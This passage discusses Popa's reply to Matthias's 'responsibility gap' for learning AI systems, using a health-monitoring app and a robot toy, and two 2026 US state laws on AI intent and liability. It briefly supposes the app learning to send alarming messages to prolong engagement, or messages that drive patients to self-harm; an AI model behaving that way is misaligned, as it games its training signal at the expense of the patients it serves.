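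Suppose the app decides too early that a patient is better and recommends nothing further, and the patient falls ill again. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that cases like this create a "responsibility gap". The designers of a learning system cannot predict or check everything it will do, so it seems unfair to blame them, and blaming the machine makes no sense either. Popa replies that the gap appears only when people leave human goals out of the description. The app was meant to monitor the patient's health and failed to, so the people behind it bear some responsibility, including the designers, the programmers and possibly the doctors who thought it suitable for this patient.

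She adds that a machine must not undermine other values while it pursues its goal. One of her examples, adapted from Matthias, is a robot toy that learns to run around the flat and injures a child. The toy may have been entertaining the child, as its designers wanted, but they also wanted it to be safe.

This gives a clear standard for judging when the app or the toy has gone wrong, even when nobody can follow the software's calculations. It is a weaker answer to Matthias. Popa concludes that the app needs better programming or training, so the designers know what to do next. But whether they were at fault the first time depends on what they could have foreseen, and she agrees with Matthias that people should not be blamed for what they could not fully control. She suggests that the designers may share responsibility with one another and with the bodies that approved the system. That may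 be the best way to compensate the patient, but it doesn't show that any of them knew or intended anything wrong.

She writes that an AI system's goal belongs to the people involved in its research, design and approval, not to the system. This claim is also open to question. If her only reason is that the goal came from them, this is the argument from origin again. And a learned goal may not have come from them in the relevant sense. If training led the app to send more alarming messages because they kept patients using it for longer, the designers' goal would explain why this was a fault but not why the app did it.

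Recent American statutes attribute intention to people rather than machines. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm. The relevant intention is the developer's or deployer's, so if the monitoring app learned by itself to send messages that drove patients to harm themselves, and nobody had intended this, the ban would apparently not apply.

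California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in the same month, applies to civil claims for harm. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The app's makers therefore could not claim that the app had acted alone, but the statute would still let them argue that they could not have foreseen what it would do.
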